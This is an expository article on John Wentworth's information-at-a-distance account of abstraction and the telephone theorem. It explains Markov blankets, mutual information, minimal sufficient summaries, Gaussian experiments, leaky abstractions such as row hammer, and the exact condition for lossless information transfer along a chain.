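# Information at a distance and the telephone theorem for abstraction

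## Background: causal graphs, information and Markov blankets

Information at a distance is a mathematical account of abstraction, the practice of replacing a complicated thing with a short description of it. It is meant to explain, for example, why someone can predict what a computer will display without knowing any voltage in its chip. A person who types "4+3" into a Python shell expects a 7 on the monitor, and is almost always right. John Wentworth used this example in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020). He argued that the exact voltages in the arithmetic-logic unit, the part of the processor that does sums, affect anything more than a few microns away only through the numbers that go in and come out. Somebody who cares only about the monitor can therefore keep those numbers and ignore the voltages.

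The forgetting can happen in stages. *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023), an outside review of Wentworth's work, starts with the electrons in a chip, replaces them with the voltages at various points, and then replaces the voltages with an idealised logic circuit. Most predictions about the computer's behaviour still hold after each step, but some don't. For example, in a row hammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that it disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits stored there. A reader of Wentworth's 2020 post raised this as a puzzle for the whole approach, because the charges that the abstraction ignores end up affecting the software.

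Wentworth was an independent researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, when he was interviewed for AXRP's episode 15, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three parts: for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains everything that matters far away; these summaries are the concepts people use in daily thought and language; and a wide variety of minds and machines learn roughly the same ones. Alignment researchers took an interest because people value things like trees, cars and other people, and nobody knows how to specify such things in terms of physics or find them reliably inside a neural network. If the hypothesis is true, a trained network should contain concepts close to the human ones, and researchers could look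 for them there. Wentworth has continued to work on the problem. *The Plan* (2025) describes natural abstraction as the obstacle that most reliably blocks otherwise workable alignment plans, and *Natural Latents* (2025), which he wrote with David Lorell, examines when two agents with different models of the world can translate each other's concepts.

One of Wentworth's arguments for the third part comes from how children learn words. A baby learns "apple" from one or two examples. By the rough count he gave on AXRP, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and everything else, and a learner with no prior leanings would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images to find the right one. So the baby must start with a short list of candidate concepts. But that list could come from the brains that humans share just as well as from the structure of the world,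 so Jenner, Lang and Chan treat agreement among people as weak evidence about minds in general. They call the evidence from neural networks mixed. The telephone theorem, Wentworth's 2021 result about which information survives over long distances, bears most directly on the first part of the hypothesis, which needs no theory of minds. The theorem uses standard concepts from probability and information theory.

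### Variables and graphs

A random variable is a quantity with a set of possible values and a probability for each. Examples are the voltage at a point on a chip and whether it rains today.

This example uses five yes-or-no variables about a garden: whether the sky is cloudy, whether it rains, whether the sprinkler runs, whether the grass is wet, and whether the path beside the grass is slippery. Half of all days are cloudy. It rains on 80% of cloudy days and 20% of clear ones, which makes half of all days rainy. The sprinkler runs on a random half of days, whatever the weather. The grass is wet exactly when it has rained or the sprinkler has run, and the path is slippery more often when the grass is wet.

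A Bayes net draws such a situation as a graph. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly, and no route along the arrows leads back to where it began. The garden looks like this:

cloudy → rain → wet grass ← sprinkler, and wet grass → slippery path

The variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent, and the one at its head is a child. Each node comes with the probabilities of its values given the values of its parents, and multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of the garden:

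P(cloudy, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(cloudy) · P(rain | cloudy) · P(sprinkler) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

The vertical bar means "given". A full table for five yes-or-no variables needs 31 separate numbers, while the net needs 10. Wentworth usually reads the arrows as causes and calls the graph a causal model. The arguments below use only the multiplication rule, so they hold for any graph that splits up the probabilities this way, causal or not.

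Two variables are independent if learning one never changes the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds once the third is known. Clouds and wet grass are not independent, because grass is wet more often on cloudy days. But for someone who already knows whether it rained, learning whether it was cloudy doesn't change the probability that the grass is wet.

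New knowledge can also make independent variables dependent. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, but once we know the grass is wet, the probability of rain is 2/3. Learning that the sprinkler ran then lowers it to 1/2, while learning that it didn't run raises it to 1.

### Two descriptions of a Markov blanket

A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the variables inside the blanket independent of those outside. Textbooks usually describe it as a set of nodes. The blanket of a single variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For rain, these are the clouds, the wet grass and the sprinkler. Once these three are known, the state of the path gives no further information about rain. The sprinkler is included because, as just described, it is evidence about the rain once the grass is known to be wet.

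Wentworth prefers to describe a blanket as a cut through the arrows. In this picture, each arrow carries the parent's value to the child. When a line divides the graph into two pieces, the arrows that cross it carry everything that passes between the pieces, and the values on those arrows form the blanket.

The multiplication rule shows why the two sides of any such line are independent given the values on the arrows that cross it. Each factor in the product belongs to one node and depends only on that node and its parents. A factor on the left can therefore depend on a variable on the right only if that variable is a parent whose arrow crosses the line. Once the values on all the crossing arrows are fixed, each left-hand factor varies only with left-hand variables, and each right-hand factor only with right-hand ones. The whole probability is then a function of the left-hand variables times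 a function of the right-hand ones, which is what independence means.

A reader once asked Wentworth how the two descriptions could agree, given that the line seems to fall in a different place on the page. The reader also suggested a translation: collect the variables at the tails of the crossing arrows, and that set is a blanket in the textbook sense for whatever else lies on either side. Wentworth confirmed this, and added that the cut explains why the children's other parents belong on the textbook list, which otherwise looks arbitrary. The trick is to draw the line around a variable together with its children. In the garden it goes around rain and wet grass, and three arrows cross it:

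- cloudy → rain, which carries the value of the clouds;
- sprinkler → wet grass, which carries the value of the sprinkler;
- wet grass → slippery path, which carries the value of the grass.

These are the same three variables as before. (A child with no children of its own sends no arrow across the line, so its value has to be added by hand. Without the path, the cut would shield rain and wet grass as a pair, but it wouldn't shield rain from the grass.)

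Another reader objected that the idea looked empty, because if every line through the graph gives a blanket, then the two sides are independent except in all the ways they are not. Wentworth largely agreed, but said that the word "all" gives the idea its content. Calling a set of variables the blanket between A and B means claiming that it covers every channel through which A and B are connected. In science, the graph isn't known in advance, so that claim can be false. An experimenter can test it by holding those variables fixed and checking whether A still predicts B.

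A box closed at noon and opened at one o'clock gives a physical example. During that hour, the inside and outside can affect each other only through the walls. Events before noon and after one are connected to the inside only through the state of the box when it closes and opens. The walls over that hour and those two states together form a Markov blanket in space and time.

### Measuring information

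A blanket tells us which variables can carry information between two parts of a system. To say how much they carry, we need a unit. The entropy of a random variable X measures how uncertain it is:

H(X) = the sum over all values x of P(x) · log2(1/P(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A variable with four values of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits. This is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the value when asking about the most likely values first. The grass, which is wet with probability 3/4, has an entropy of about 0.81 bits.

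Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone learns Y. If the sprinkler ran, the grass is wet and no uncertainty remains. If it didn't, the grass is wet exactly when it rained, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average is 0.5 bits. Learning that the sprinkler didn't run raises the uncertainty from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, but on average an observation can never increase entropy.

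Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The mutual information between the grass and the sprinkler is 0.81 − 0.5, or about 0.31 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so the grass carries as much information about the sprinkler as the sprinkler does about the grass. It is zero only when the two variables are independent. It also works for continuous quantities. If a length is normally distributed and a ruler adds independent normal noise, the reading carries ½ · log2(1 + S/N) bits about the length, where S is the variance of the length and N is the variance of the noise. The reading carries exactly 1 bit when S is three times N, and it would carry infinitely many if there were no noise.

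Often a small part of the data holds all the information that anyone wants from it. A sufficient statistic is a function of one variable that keeps everything the variable says about another. The standard example, which Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a Duke University course on information theory, works through, is a bent coin with an unknown chance of heads. Toss it ten times and suppose three heads come up. There are 120 orders in which three heads can fall among ten tosses, and given the total, each of them has probability 1/120 however bent the coin is. The order therefore says nothing about the bend. The number of heads is sufficient, and in terms of mutual information,

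I(bend; all ten tosses) = I(bend; number of heads)

The complete record of tosses is also a sufficient statistic, but not a useful one, because it doesn't compress the data. Sufficient statistics are interesting when they are much smaller than the data. A minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so it discards as much as possible without losing anything relevant.

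### The data processing inequality

A Markov chain is a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. For example, cloudy → rain → wet grass → slippery path is a Markov chain, with the sprinkler acting as noise in the middle. According to Xie, the best definition is that past and future are conditionally independent given the present. This condition is symmetric between past and future, so a Markov chain read backwards is still a Markov chain.

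Nested Markov blankets also form a chain. Wentworth described them on AXRP as spheres in space and time, one inside the next, although the shape doesn't matter. Anything connecting an inner blanket to an outer one must pass through the blankets in between. The variable at the centre is the source, M0, and the successive blankets around it are the layers M1, M2 and so on. Each layer depends on the source only through the layer just inside it.

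The data processing inequality says that later variables in a chain cannot know more about the source than earlier ones:

I(M0; M2) ≤ I(M0; M1)

The proof needs one more quantity. The conditional mutual information I(X; Z | Y) is the further reduction in uncertainty about X that Z brings to someone who already knows Y, that is, H(X | Y) − H(X | Y, Z). It is never negative, because observations cannot increase entropy on average. Learning two variables together reduces uncertainty by the same total as learning them one after the other, in either order. This is the chain rule, and applied to M1 and M2 it gives two expressions for the same number:

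I(M0; M1, M2) = I(M0; M1) + I(M0; M2 | M1)

I(M0; M1, M2) = I(M0; M2) + I(M0; M1 | M2)

In a Markov chain, M2 has nothing to add about the source once M1 is known, so the last term of the first line is zero. Setting the two lines equal leaves

I(M0; M1) = I(M0; M2) + I(M0; M1 | M2)

and since the final term cannot be negative, the inequality follows. The equation also gives the exact size of the loss: it is whatever M1 could still tell about the source to someone who already knows M2.

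In the garden, take the clouds as the source. Rain carries about 0.28 bits about them. The grass is wet on 90% of cloudy days and 60% of clear ones, which works out at only about 0.09 bits. The sprinkler has blurred the signal, and no analysis of the grass alone, however clever, can recover the difference. The same argument applies at every later step, so along a chain of any length

I(M0; M1) ≥ I(M0; M2) ≥ I(M0; M3) ≥ …

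## Defining an abstraction as what matters far away

The data processing inequality limits how much information about the source can reach a distant layer, but it doesn't determine which details get there. Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* starts from the question of which details do, and defines a good summary of a thing as one that keeps whatever is relevant to variables far from it and drops the rest. This definition came a year before the telephone theorem and requires only a choice of which variables count as near, rather than a chain of layers.

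In the Python example, the monitor is far from the processor, and the summary consists of the numbers going in and out. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can likewise treat every other star as a point, keeping its total mass and centre of mass. Someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles has to choose streets at both ends, but the Bay Area part of the route affects the Los Angeles part only through which highway it joins for the middle of the trip and roughly how long it takes.

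Sometimes the right summary is empty, as in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of drawing random samples in which each sample is a small modification of the last. Samples many steps apart are roughly independent, so nothing about one helps to predict the other.

Dropping the rest is usually an approximation, as the star shows. If a star consists of two equal lumps, each at a distance a from the centre of mass and both in line with an observer at a distance r, its gravitational potential at the observer is 1/(1 − (a/r)²) times that of a single point with the same mass. The point-mass summary is wrong by about 1% when r is ten times a, and by one part in a million when r is a thousand times a.

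### The condition

Each variable Xi comes with a set of variables that count as near it. Everything outside that set is far. A summary f(Xi) is adequate if

P(far variables | f(Xi)) = P(far variables | Xi)

Someone who knows only the summary makes the same predictions about the far variables as someone who knows Xi in full. The near set can be a region of space and time, or whatever lies inside some Markov blanket. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that nested blankets can lie close together or far apart, so they give no unit of distance. Wentworth agreed and said that the blankets only define what "far away" means.

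The condition covers all the far variables together. Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. An adequate summary of the house must contain both signals, even though a receiver in either beam picks up only one.

Defining abstraction by distance solves a problem in Wentworth's earlier post, *What is Abstraction?*. There he started with a set of questions and defined the abstract model as the information needed to answer them. He noticed that anyone could cheat by taking an arbitrary summary and then choosing questions it answers. A reader gave the extreme example of sorting DNA sequences by whether a certain scrambling function turns them into a prime number. This is a real property of DNA that somebody might care about, but it is useful for very few purposes. Under the later definition, the questions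 are about whatever is far away, so nobody can choose them to suit the summary, though there is still some freedom in choosing the variables and the near sets.

### Averaging over what is nearby

The near variables don't appear in the equation, because the probabilities average over them. This matters when the relevance of one variable depends on another. Suppose a program returns A if a switch is on and B if it is off, where A, B and the switch are independent fair coin flips. A determines the output when the switch is on and is irrelevant otherwise.

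Wentworth answers that only the far variables matter, so the near ones can take their usual spread of values. If the switch is near A, the output is 1 with probability 3/4 when A is 1 and 1/4 when A is 0, so A belongs in the summary.

Averaging can also remove a variable completely. If the program instead returns 1 exactly when A and the switch differ, the output is 50–50 whatever A is, so the smallest summary of A is empty. A would still help someone who knew the switch's setting predict the output, and the definition allows for this. If a copy of the setting also travels far away, the copy and the output together reveal A, so the summary must include A.

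### The smallest adequate summary

Many summaries pass the test, including Xi itself. The smallest is the function φ that maps each value x to the conditional distribution P(far variables | Xi = x).

This function is adequate because all the values of Xi that share a φ lead to the same predictions, so averaging over them changes nothing. To see that it is the smallest, take any adequate summary f and two values x and x′ with f(x) = f(x′). Then

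P(far | x) = P(far | f(x)) = P(far | f(x′)) = P(far | x′)

and so φ(x) = φ(x′). Anyone who knows f can therefore work out φ, which means that φ never contains more information than f. It is a minimal sufficient statistic of Xi for the far variables.

Suppose a distant lamp comes on with probability 90% if a fair die shows an even number and 20% if it shows an odd one. The six faces lead to only two different predictions, so the smallest adequate summary of the roll is whether the number is even. That summary takes 1 bit, while the full roll takes about 2.58 bits.

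The smallest summary can be hard to use or to find. A reader of *What is Abstraction?* asked whether a summary would still be an abstraction if somebody encrypted it and hid the key in the solution to a very hard puzzle. Wentworth replied that he was in effect assuming unlimited computing power, and that he expected a version of probability theory for limited reasoners to exclude such cases. *Computing Natural Abstractions*, his later post on numerical experiments, describes the general problem of finding the summary as #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a hard puzzle.

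### Predicting the effects of interventions

A driver choosing between routes wants to know what will happen if she takes one of them, which is a different question from what usually happens to people who do. Wentworth therefore adds a causal condition. The notation do(X = x) means reaching in and setting X to x, as opposed to observing that X is x. The condition is

P(far | do(Xi = x)) = P(far | do(Xi = x′)) whenever f(x) = f(x′)

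It must also hold when someone sets any of the far variables to any values. A plan such as "reach the highway by noon" is useful only if it works with every route through Los Angeles that the driver might choose later.

Neither condition guarantees the other. A hospital might have half its patients severely ill and half mildly ill, and treat only the severe cases. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 60% in severe cases, and would raise it from 60% to 100% in mild ones. In the hospital's records, 60% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients recover. If severity is a near variable and recovery is a far one, an empty summary of the treatment is adequate for prediction. But 80% would recover if everybody were treated and 40% if nobody were, so a summary for planning has to include the treatment.

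We can't learn this from the records alone. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* cites a theorem that, without further assumptions, it is generally impossible to infer the results of interventions from observations. In Wentworth's strongest version, the summary must support correct predictions whether someone observes Xi or sets it, and whatever anyone does to the far variables.

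That condition is too strong for many physical summaries. The density and temperature of a small cell of fluid predict its behaviour well, but not if someone pushes all its molecules into one corner. Under a weaker condition, we set the density and temperature, then pick the molecules' positions at random from the arrangements that fit.

All these conditions test a summary that someone has already proposed. *Neural Causal Abstractions* makes the same complaint about the academic definitions of causal abstraction. Using them to check whether a simple model is an abstraction of a detailed one requires having both models, but in practice neither is available.

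### Summaries of a whole system

So far only one variable has had a summary. The slides of a talk that is also called *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* apply the definition to many variables at once. Take X1, X2, …, Xk, no two of them near each other, and give each an adequate summary: f1, f2, …, fk. Once f1 is known, X1 is independent of all the others, so

P(X1, X2, …, Xk) = P(X1 | f1) · P(f1, X2, …, Xk)

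The same step then replaces X2 with f2 in the last factor, and so on down the list. The result is

P(X1, …, Xk) = P(X1 | f1) · … · P(Xk | fk) · P(f1, …, fk)

The variables are therefore independent given their summaries. The last factor models the system using only the summaries, and each other factor fills in the details of one variable without using the other variables.

On a computer chip, this means that the exact voltages in widely separated wires are roughly independent once the zeros and ones are known. The independence is only approximate because, as *What is Abstraction?* notes, 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a zero, but in rare cases noise in the wires produces a wrong output. The formula also doesn't guarantee this independence for wires that lie side by side.

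### The Gaussian case

When all the variables are Gaussian, that is, jointly normally distributed, a computer can find the smallest summary with ordinary matrix operations. Let X be one group of variables and Y a group far away, all with mean zero, and suppose that no variable in X is an exact combination of the others. The cross-covariance Cov(Y, X) is a table with a row for each variable in Y and a column for each variable in X. Each entry is the average product of the two. The best prediction of Y from X is then

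E(Y | X) = A·X, where A = Cov(Y, X) · Cov(X, X)⁻¹

The remaining uncertainty about Y is the same for every value of X, so X affects the distribution of Y only by moving its centre to A·X. Two values of X therefore lead to the same predictions exactly when they give the same A·X, which makes this linear prediction the smallest adequate summary. The number of separate quantities in it is the rank of A, the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. This is also the rank of the cross-covariance, because multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the rank.

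As an example, let X consist of three independent variables with variance 1, and let

Y1 = X1 + X2 + X3 + noise

Y2 = 2·X1 + 2·X2 + 2·X3 + noise

The rows of the cross-covariance are (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2). The second is twice the first, so the rank is 1, and the sum X1 + X2 + X3 is an adequate summary. For example, X = (3, 0, 0) and X = (1, 1, 1) both give predictions of 3 for Y1 and 6 for Y2. If Y2 were X1 − X2 + noise instead, the second row would be (1, −1, 0), the rank would be 2, and the summary would need two numbers.

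### Experiments with random networks and gravity

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* states the first part of the hypothesis as the claim that, for most systems, these summaries are far smaller than the system. On AXRP, Wentworth gave the example of his water bottle, which contains roughly a mole of particles. Six numbers describe its position and orientation, and the lid adds at most about six more.

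*Computing Natural Abstractions* looked for the same effect in an artificial world. Wentworth generated a network of 50,000 Gaussian variables, each a random linear combination of its parents plus independent noise. He laid the network out in a plane so that arrows ran only between neighbours, and then picked two distant neighbourhoods with 109 and 129 variables. To estimate the rank of the cross-covariance between them, he used a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent pieces and gives the strength of each. These strengths are the singular values, and the number that aren't zero is the rank. The five largest were about

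598,000, 121, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002

The same numbers appear in the talk slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. The outline of the slides begins with billiards and electronics, but the numbers come from the random network, not from a simulation of balls or circuits.

Wentworth attributed the smallest values to rounding errors and concluded that the summary had at most seven dimensions, and probably about three. When he replaced the second neighbourhood with a third one elsewhere, he again found about three dimensions, and the two leading components matched the earlier ones with correlations of about 0.996. He also checked that the method wasn't merely finding the edge of the neighbourhood, which is a Markov blanket and so always an adequate summary. As he enlarged the neighbourhood, its edge grew but the summary stayed about the same size.

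The results depend partly on how he built the network. He set the strength of the connections at the borderline between too weak, where noise wipes out everything over a distance, and too strong, where a single component dominates the whole network. He regarded this as the hardest case. He also tried networks in which any two variables might be connected, so that nothing is more than a few steps from anything else. The summaries there had 10 or 12 dimensions, which weren't reliably the same for different distant neighbourhoods.

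The post uses the singular vectors as the weights of the summary variables, which is not correct in general. Suppose that X2 is X1 plus some noise, and that Y is X1 plus separate noise. Y has the same covariance with X1 as with X2, so the singular vector weights them equally and gives X1 + X2. The right summary is X1 alone, because X2 adds only noise. The formula for A avoids this mistake by including Cov(X, X)⁻¹. Both methods give the right rank, but the match of 0.996 is between directions of covariance, which may match less closely once they are converted into summaries.

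The other problem is that covariances depend on the scale of the variables, so a component with a small singular value can still carry a good deal of information. *Introduction*, the opening post of a series on Gaussian models of abstraction, uses a better measure. It transforms the two groups into independent pairs of variables, one from each group, and measures the correlation ρ within each pair. A pair carries −½ · log2(1 − ρ²) bits, which is about 1.2 bits when ρ is 0.9 and less than 0.01 bits when ρ is 0.1, whatever the units. The steep fall in Wentworth's singular values shows that a few components account for nearly all the covariance, but it is weaker evidence that they account for nearly all the information.

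*A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system* uses gravity as its example instead of random networks. It places two clusters of particles at random in separate cubes and calculates how the gravitational potential at each particle in one cluster responds to small movements of the particles in the other. The published code uses 500 particles in one cluster and 450 in the other. In the run shown, the singular values fell in steps. A handful of components gave a rough answer, and about 120 reached the limit of the computer's precision, compared with the 1,500 numbers needed to describe the positions of 500 particles. Very distant clusters should need only the three coordinates of the centre of mass, and overlapping clusters might have no short summary. The method relies on linear approximation, which breaks down in chaotic systems.

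In the gravity test, the length of the summary depends on how much precision someone wants. The 2020 definition instead requires exactly equal predictions, so the summary must keep every component that has any effect, however small. A natural way to relax the definition is to measure the information the summary loses, I(Xi; far variables | f(Xi)), which is zero exactly when the summary is adequate.

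### Leaky abstractions

Joel on Software's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." One of its examples is looping over a large two-dimensional array, which can take far longer by rows than by columns, or the reverse, because one order causes many more page faults, which are slow. A programmer who thinks of memory as one long row of identical cells will predict the array's contents correctly but get the running time wrong. By Wentworth's definition, that picture of memory is adequate if the far variables include only the array's contents, but not if they include the time at which the program finishes.

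Row hammer is a harder case because it corrupts even the memory's contents. Slides from MIT attribute the disturbance to memory cells that are too close together to be electrically isolated, so activating one row drains a little charge from vulnerable cells in the next. The chip regularly restores the charge, but sometimes a bit flips first.

Two cells can both hold a 1 while one has less charge and is closer to flipping. If a flip would change what appears on the monitor, the exact charge affects predictions about something far away, so the bit is not an adequate summary of the cell. Row hammer therefore shows that zeros and ones don't adequately summarize this particular chip, but it is not a counterexample to the definition.

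How much the failure matters depends on who is using the computer. Suppose that a weakly charged cell flips with probability 1/2 when a program hammers the row beside it, that a fully charged cell never flips, and that one program in a billion hammers that row. Averaged over all programs, knowing the charge changes the probability of a flip by one in two billion, so someone who only wants to know what the monitor will display can ignore the charge. But if an attacker is certain to hammer the row, knowing the charge changes the probability by 1/2.

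The causal condition is stricter, because it has to hold whatever anyone does to the far variables. An attacker can write any program, and that program may start on another computer, far from the memory cell. The zeros and ones therefore fail the causal condition even on a chip that nobody has ever attacked. An approximate version of the predictive condition is enough for everyday use, but an engineer who wants a secure computer needs the causal condition.

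The remedy is to enlarge the summary, perhaps only slightly. For example, it could include how often each row's neighbours have been active since the chip last restored that row's charge. Naseredini and Berger are working on a formal model along these lines. They ask whether it can describe row hammer without modelling the physics of the device, and argue that it must state explicitly how reading one part of memory can, with some probability, change another.

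The missing charge directly affects only things nearby. But the flipped bit reaches the monitor, because the rest of the computer copies it as accurately as it would have copied the correct one.

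## Information loss along a chain and the condition for exact preservation

Wentworth named his theorem after the children's game of Telephone, in which each player whispers to the next what she heard from the previous one, and the last player's version is usually unrecognisable. In the theorem, each layer of a causal graph corresponds to a player. A computer can copy a bit thousands of times without changing it, but most information passing through a causal graph degrades as the whispered message does.

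The core of the theorem gives the exact condition under which a player, in a single whisper, passes on everything she knew about the original message. Statisticians and information theorists proved this part about forty years before Wentworth did.

### From nested blankets to a chain

We can turn a causal graph into a chain of layers by drawing a closed loop around the source M0, a larger loop around that one, and so on. Layer Mn consists of the values on the arrows that cross the n-th loop. These values form a Markov blanket.

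The layers form a Markov chain. Each variable in Mn+1 is at the tail of an arrow that crosses loop n+1. If the variable lies inside loop n, that arrow also crosses loop n, so Mn already contains the variable's value. Every other variable in Mn+1 lies outside loop n. By the same argument in the other direction, every variable in the earlier layers either lies inside loop n or has its value in Mn. Given Mn, the variables inside loop n are independent of those outside, so Mn+1 is independent of all the earlier layers.

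Neighbouring layers can overlap. If one long arrow crosses two loops, its value belongs to both layers, and the step between them preserves it automatically. The layers can also be moments in time. The complete states of a sealed box at one, two and three o'clock form a chain, because the box's past affects its future only through its present. Taking every tenth layer of a chain also gives a chain with the same limit.

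### How much a chain can lose

Information about the source never increases along a chain and is never negative, so the sequence I(M0; M1), I(M0; M2), I(M0; M3), … approaches a limit, which is the amount of information that remains at arbitrarily large distances. The formal proof of the telephone theorem in *Natural Abstractions* starts from this observation.

The proof of the data processing inequality also gave the size of each loss:

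I(M0; Mn) − I(M0; Mn+1) = I(M0; Mn | Mn+1)

When we add up the losses from the source onwards, every intermediate term cancels, and the total up to layer Mn+1 is

H(M0) − I(M0; Mn+1)

The total information lost along a chain of any length cannot exceed H(M0). If the source has 10 bits of entropy, for example, the chain can lose at most 10 bits, so all but a limited number of steps must be nearly lossless. A continuous source may have infinite entropy, but the total loss after the first step cannot exceed I(M0; M1), so it is still bounded if I(M0; M1) is finite.

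The limit can be zero, and knowing that it exists isn't enough to work out when the losses happen. In a game of telephone, a thousand players can pass a message on perfectly before one mishears it.

### A bit with a 10% chance of flipping

Suppose the message is a single fair coin flip, and each player passes on the bit she heard with probability 0.9 and the opposite bit with probability 0.1. Let e(n) be the probability that player n has the wrong bit. Player n+1 is wrong if she flips a correct bit or faithfully repeats a wrong one, so

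e(n+1) = 0.1 · (1 − e(n)) + 0.9 · e(n) = 0.1 + 0.8 · e(n)

Someone who guesses at random is wrong half the time. Subtracting both sides from ½ shows how quickly the players approach that:

½ − e(n+1) = 0.8 · (½ − e(n))

Each step therefore removes a fifth of the remaining advantage over guessing. At the source the advantage is ½, which gives

e(n) = ½ · (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

Player n's information about the original bit equals 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e(n).

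| Steps from the source | Chance of a wrong bit | Information about the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 bits |
| 5 | 34% | 0.079 bits |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 49.4% | 0.0001 bits |

The first step loses 0.47 bits, the second 0.21 and the third 0.12. The losses add up to exactly 1 bit, the whole entropy of the source. After the first few steps, the remaining information is nearly proportional to the square of the advantage over guessing, so each step keeps about 0.8², or 64%, of the information. More careful players only delay the loss. If each player makes a mistake 1% of the time, about 0.0002 bits remain after 200 steps.

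Engineers know this game as a cascade of binary symmetric channels. A channel turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities, and a binary symmetric channel flips zeros and ones equally often. Silverman's *On binary channels and their cascades* (1955) analysed such cascades. EPFL's *Information Theory and Coding Homework 8* (2022) has a problem in which students prove that, for a general error rate p, the chance of a wrong bit after n channels is ½ · (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ), and that the information tends to zero as n grows unless p is 0 or 1. It also states that the capacity of the whole cascade tends to zero if nobody processes the message at the stations in between.

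No information is lost when p = 1 either, though this is less obvious than when p = 0. Every player reports the opposite of what she heard, so every second player has the wrong bit, but any player who knows her place in the row can work out the original.

Now let the message consist of two independent fair coin flips. The players garble the first bit 10% of the time, as before, and copy the second one exactly. The information about the source is then 1.53 bits after one step, 1.079 after five and 1.0001 after twenty. It approaches 1 bit, all of it from the second flip. A 10% error rate is fairly low for a single step, but over a long row, only information that almost every player passes on almost exactly survives.

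### When a step loses nothing

Leon Lang, one of the three reviewers of Wentworth's work, gives the exact condition for a lossless step in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. He assumes that each variable has only finitely many values. Since M0, Mn and Mn+1 form a chain on their own, it is enough to consider M0 → M1 → M2. The two layers carry equal information about the source,

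I(M0; M1) = I(M0; M2)

if and only if there are functions f1 and f2 that meet two conditions:

1. f1(M1) = f2(M2) with probability 1.
2. P(M0 | M1) = P(M0 | f1(M1)) and P(M0 | M2) = P(M0 | f2(M2)).

The first condition is a deterministic constraint between the layers. The second makes each function a sufficient statistic of its layer for the source.

Each condition is easy to meet without the other. Two functions that always return zero meet the first, because they agree with probability 1, and a function that returns the whole layer meets the second, because it keeps everything. In the game with two bits, the second bit meets the first condition at every step but fails the second. The garbled bit still carries some information about its original value, and every step loses some of that information.

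San Martín, Mouchart and Rolin (2005), in *Ignorable Common Information, Null Sets and Basu's First Theorem*, give a small example that shows how much a lossless step can change. With numbers filled in, M1 takes the values a, b and c, M2 takes the values x, y and z, and the pairs have these probabilities:

| | M2 = x | M2 = y | M2 = z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M1 = a** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **M1 = b** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
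| **M1 = c** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The source is a bit that equals 0 with probability 0.9 if M1 = a, and with probability 0.2 if M1 = b or M1 = c.

Both layers carry about 0.40 bits about the source, even though the step from M1 to M2 erases the difference between b and c and adds a random choice between x and y. Only 1 bit of M1's 1.5 bits of entropy gets through, but the lost half bit only distinguishes b from c, which have the same implications for the source. To meet the two conditions, let f1 map a to 0.9 and both b and c to 0.2, and let f2 map x and y to 0.9 and z to 0.2. The two functions always give the same value, although the layers have no values in common.

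In this example, M1 was already an unreliable report, so nobody knows the source for certain, but the next step preserved M1's contents perfectly. Similarly, the first player in a game of telephone can garble a message badly, but if all the others repeat her exactly, no more information is lost.

### The proof in both directions

The functions f1 and f2 in the example are posterior summaries. The function f1 maps each value m1 of the first layer to the probability distribution P(M0 | M1 = m1), and f2 does the same for the second layer. If the source has only two values, a single probability describes the distribution. A posterior summary maps a faraway value to a probability distribution over the source, whereas φ in the previous definition of abstraction mapped a nearby value to predictions about far variables.

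Suppose first that the two layers carry equal information. The loss I(M0; M1 | M2) is then zero, so M1 has nothing to add about the source for someone who already knows M2. This makes M0 → M2 → M1 a Markov chain as well as M0 → M1 → M2. Now take any two values m1 and m2 that can occur together. By the original chain, m2 adds nothing to m1, and by the new one, m1 adds nothing to m2:

P(M0 | m1) = P(M0 | m1, m2) = P(M0 | m2)

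In other words, f1(m1) = f2(m2). Pairs of values that cannot occur together have total probability zero, so f1(M1) = f2(M2) with probability 1, which is the first condition.

The second condition holds for the same reason that φ was an adequate summary. Values of a layer that share a posterior imply the same thing about the source, so averaging over them does not change that posterior.

Now suppose instead that we have some pair of functions that meets both conditions, whether or not they are the posterior summaries. Then

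I(M0; M1) = I(M0; f1(M1)) = I(M0; f2(M2)) = I(M0; M2)

The first and last equalities hold because a sufficient statistic keeps all the information. The middle one holds because f1(M1) and f2(M2) are equal with probability 1.

Lang proves the converse by comparing individual values. In a footnote he asks whether f2(M2) can replace f1(M1) inside a conditional probability, and decides that it probably can. For finite variables it can, because the events f1(M1) = v and f2(M2) = v differ only in outcomes whose total probability is zero, which cannot change a conditional probability.

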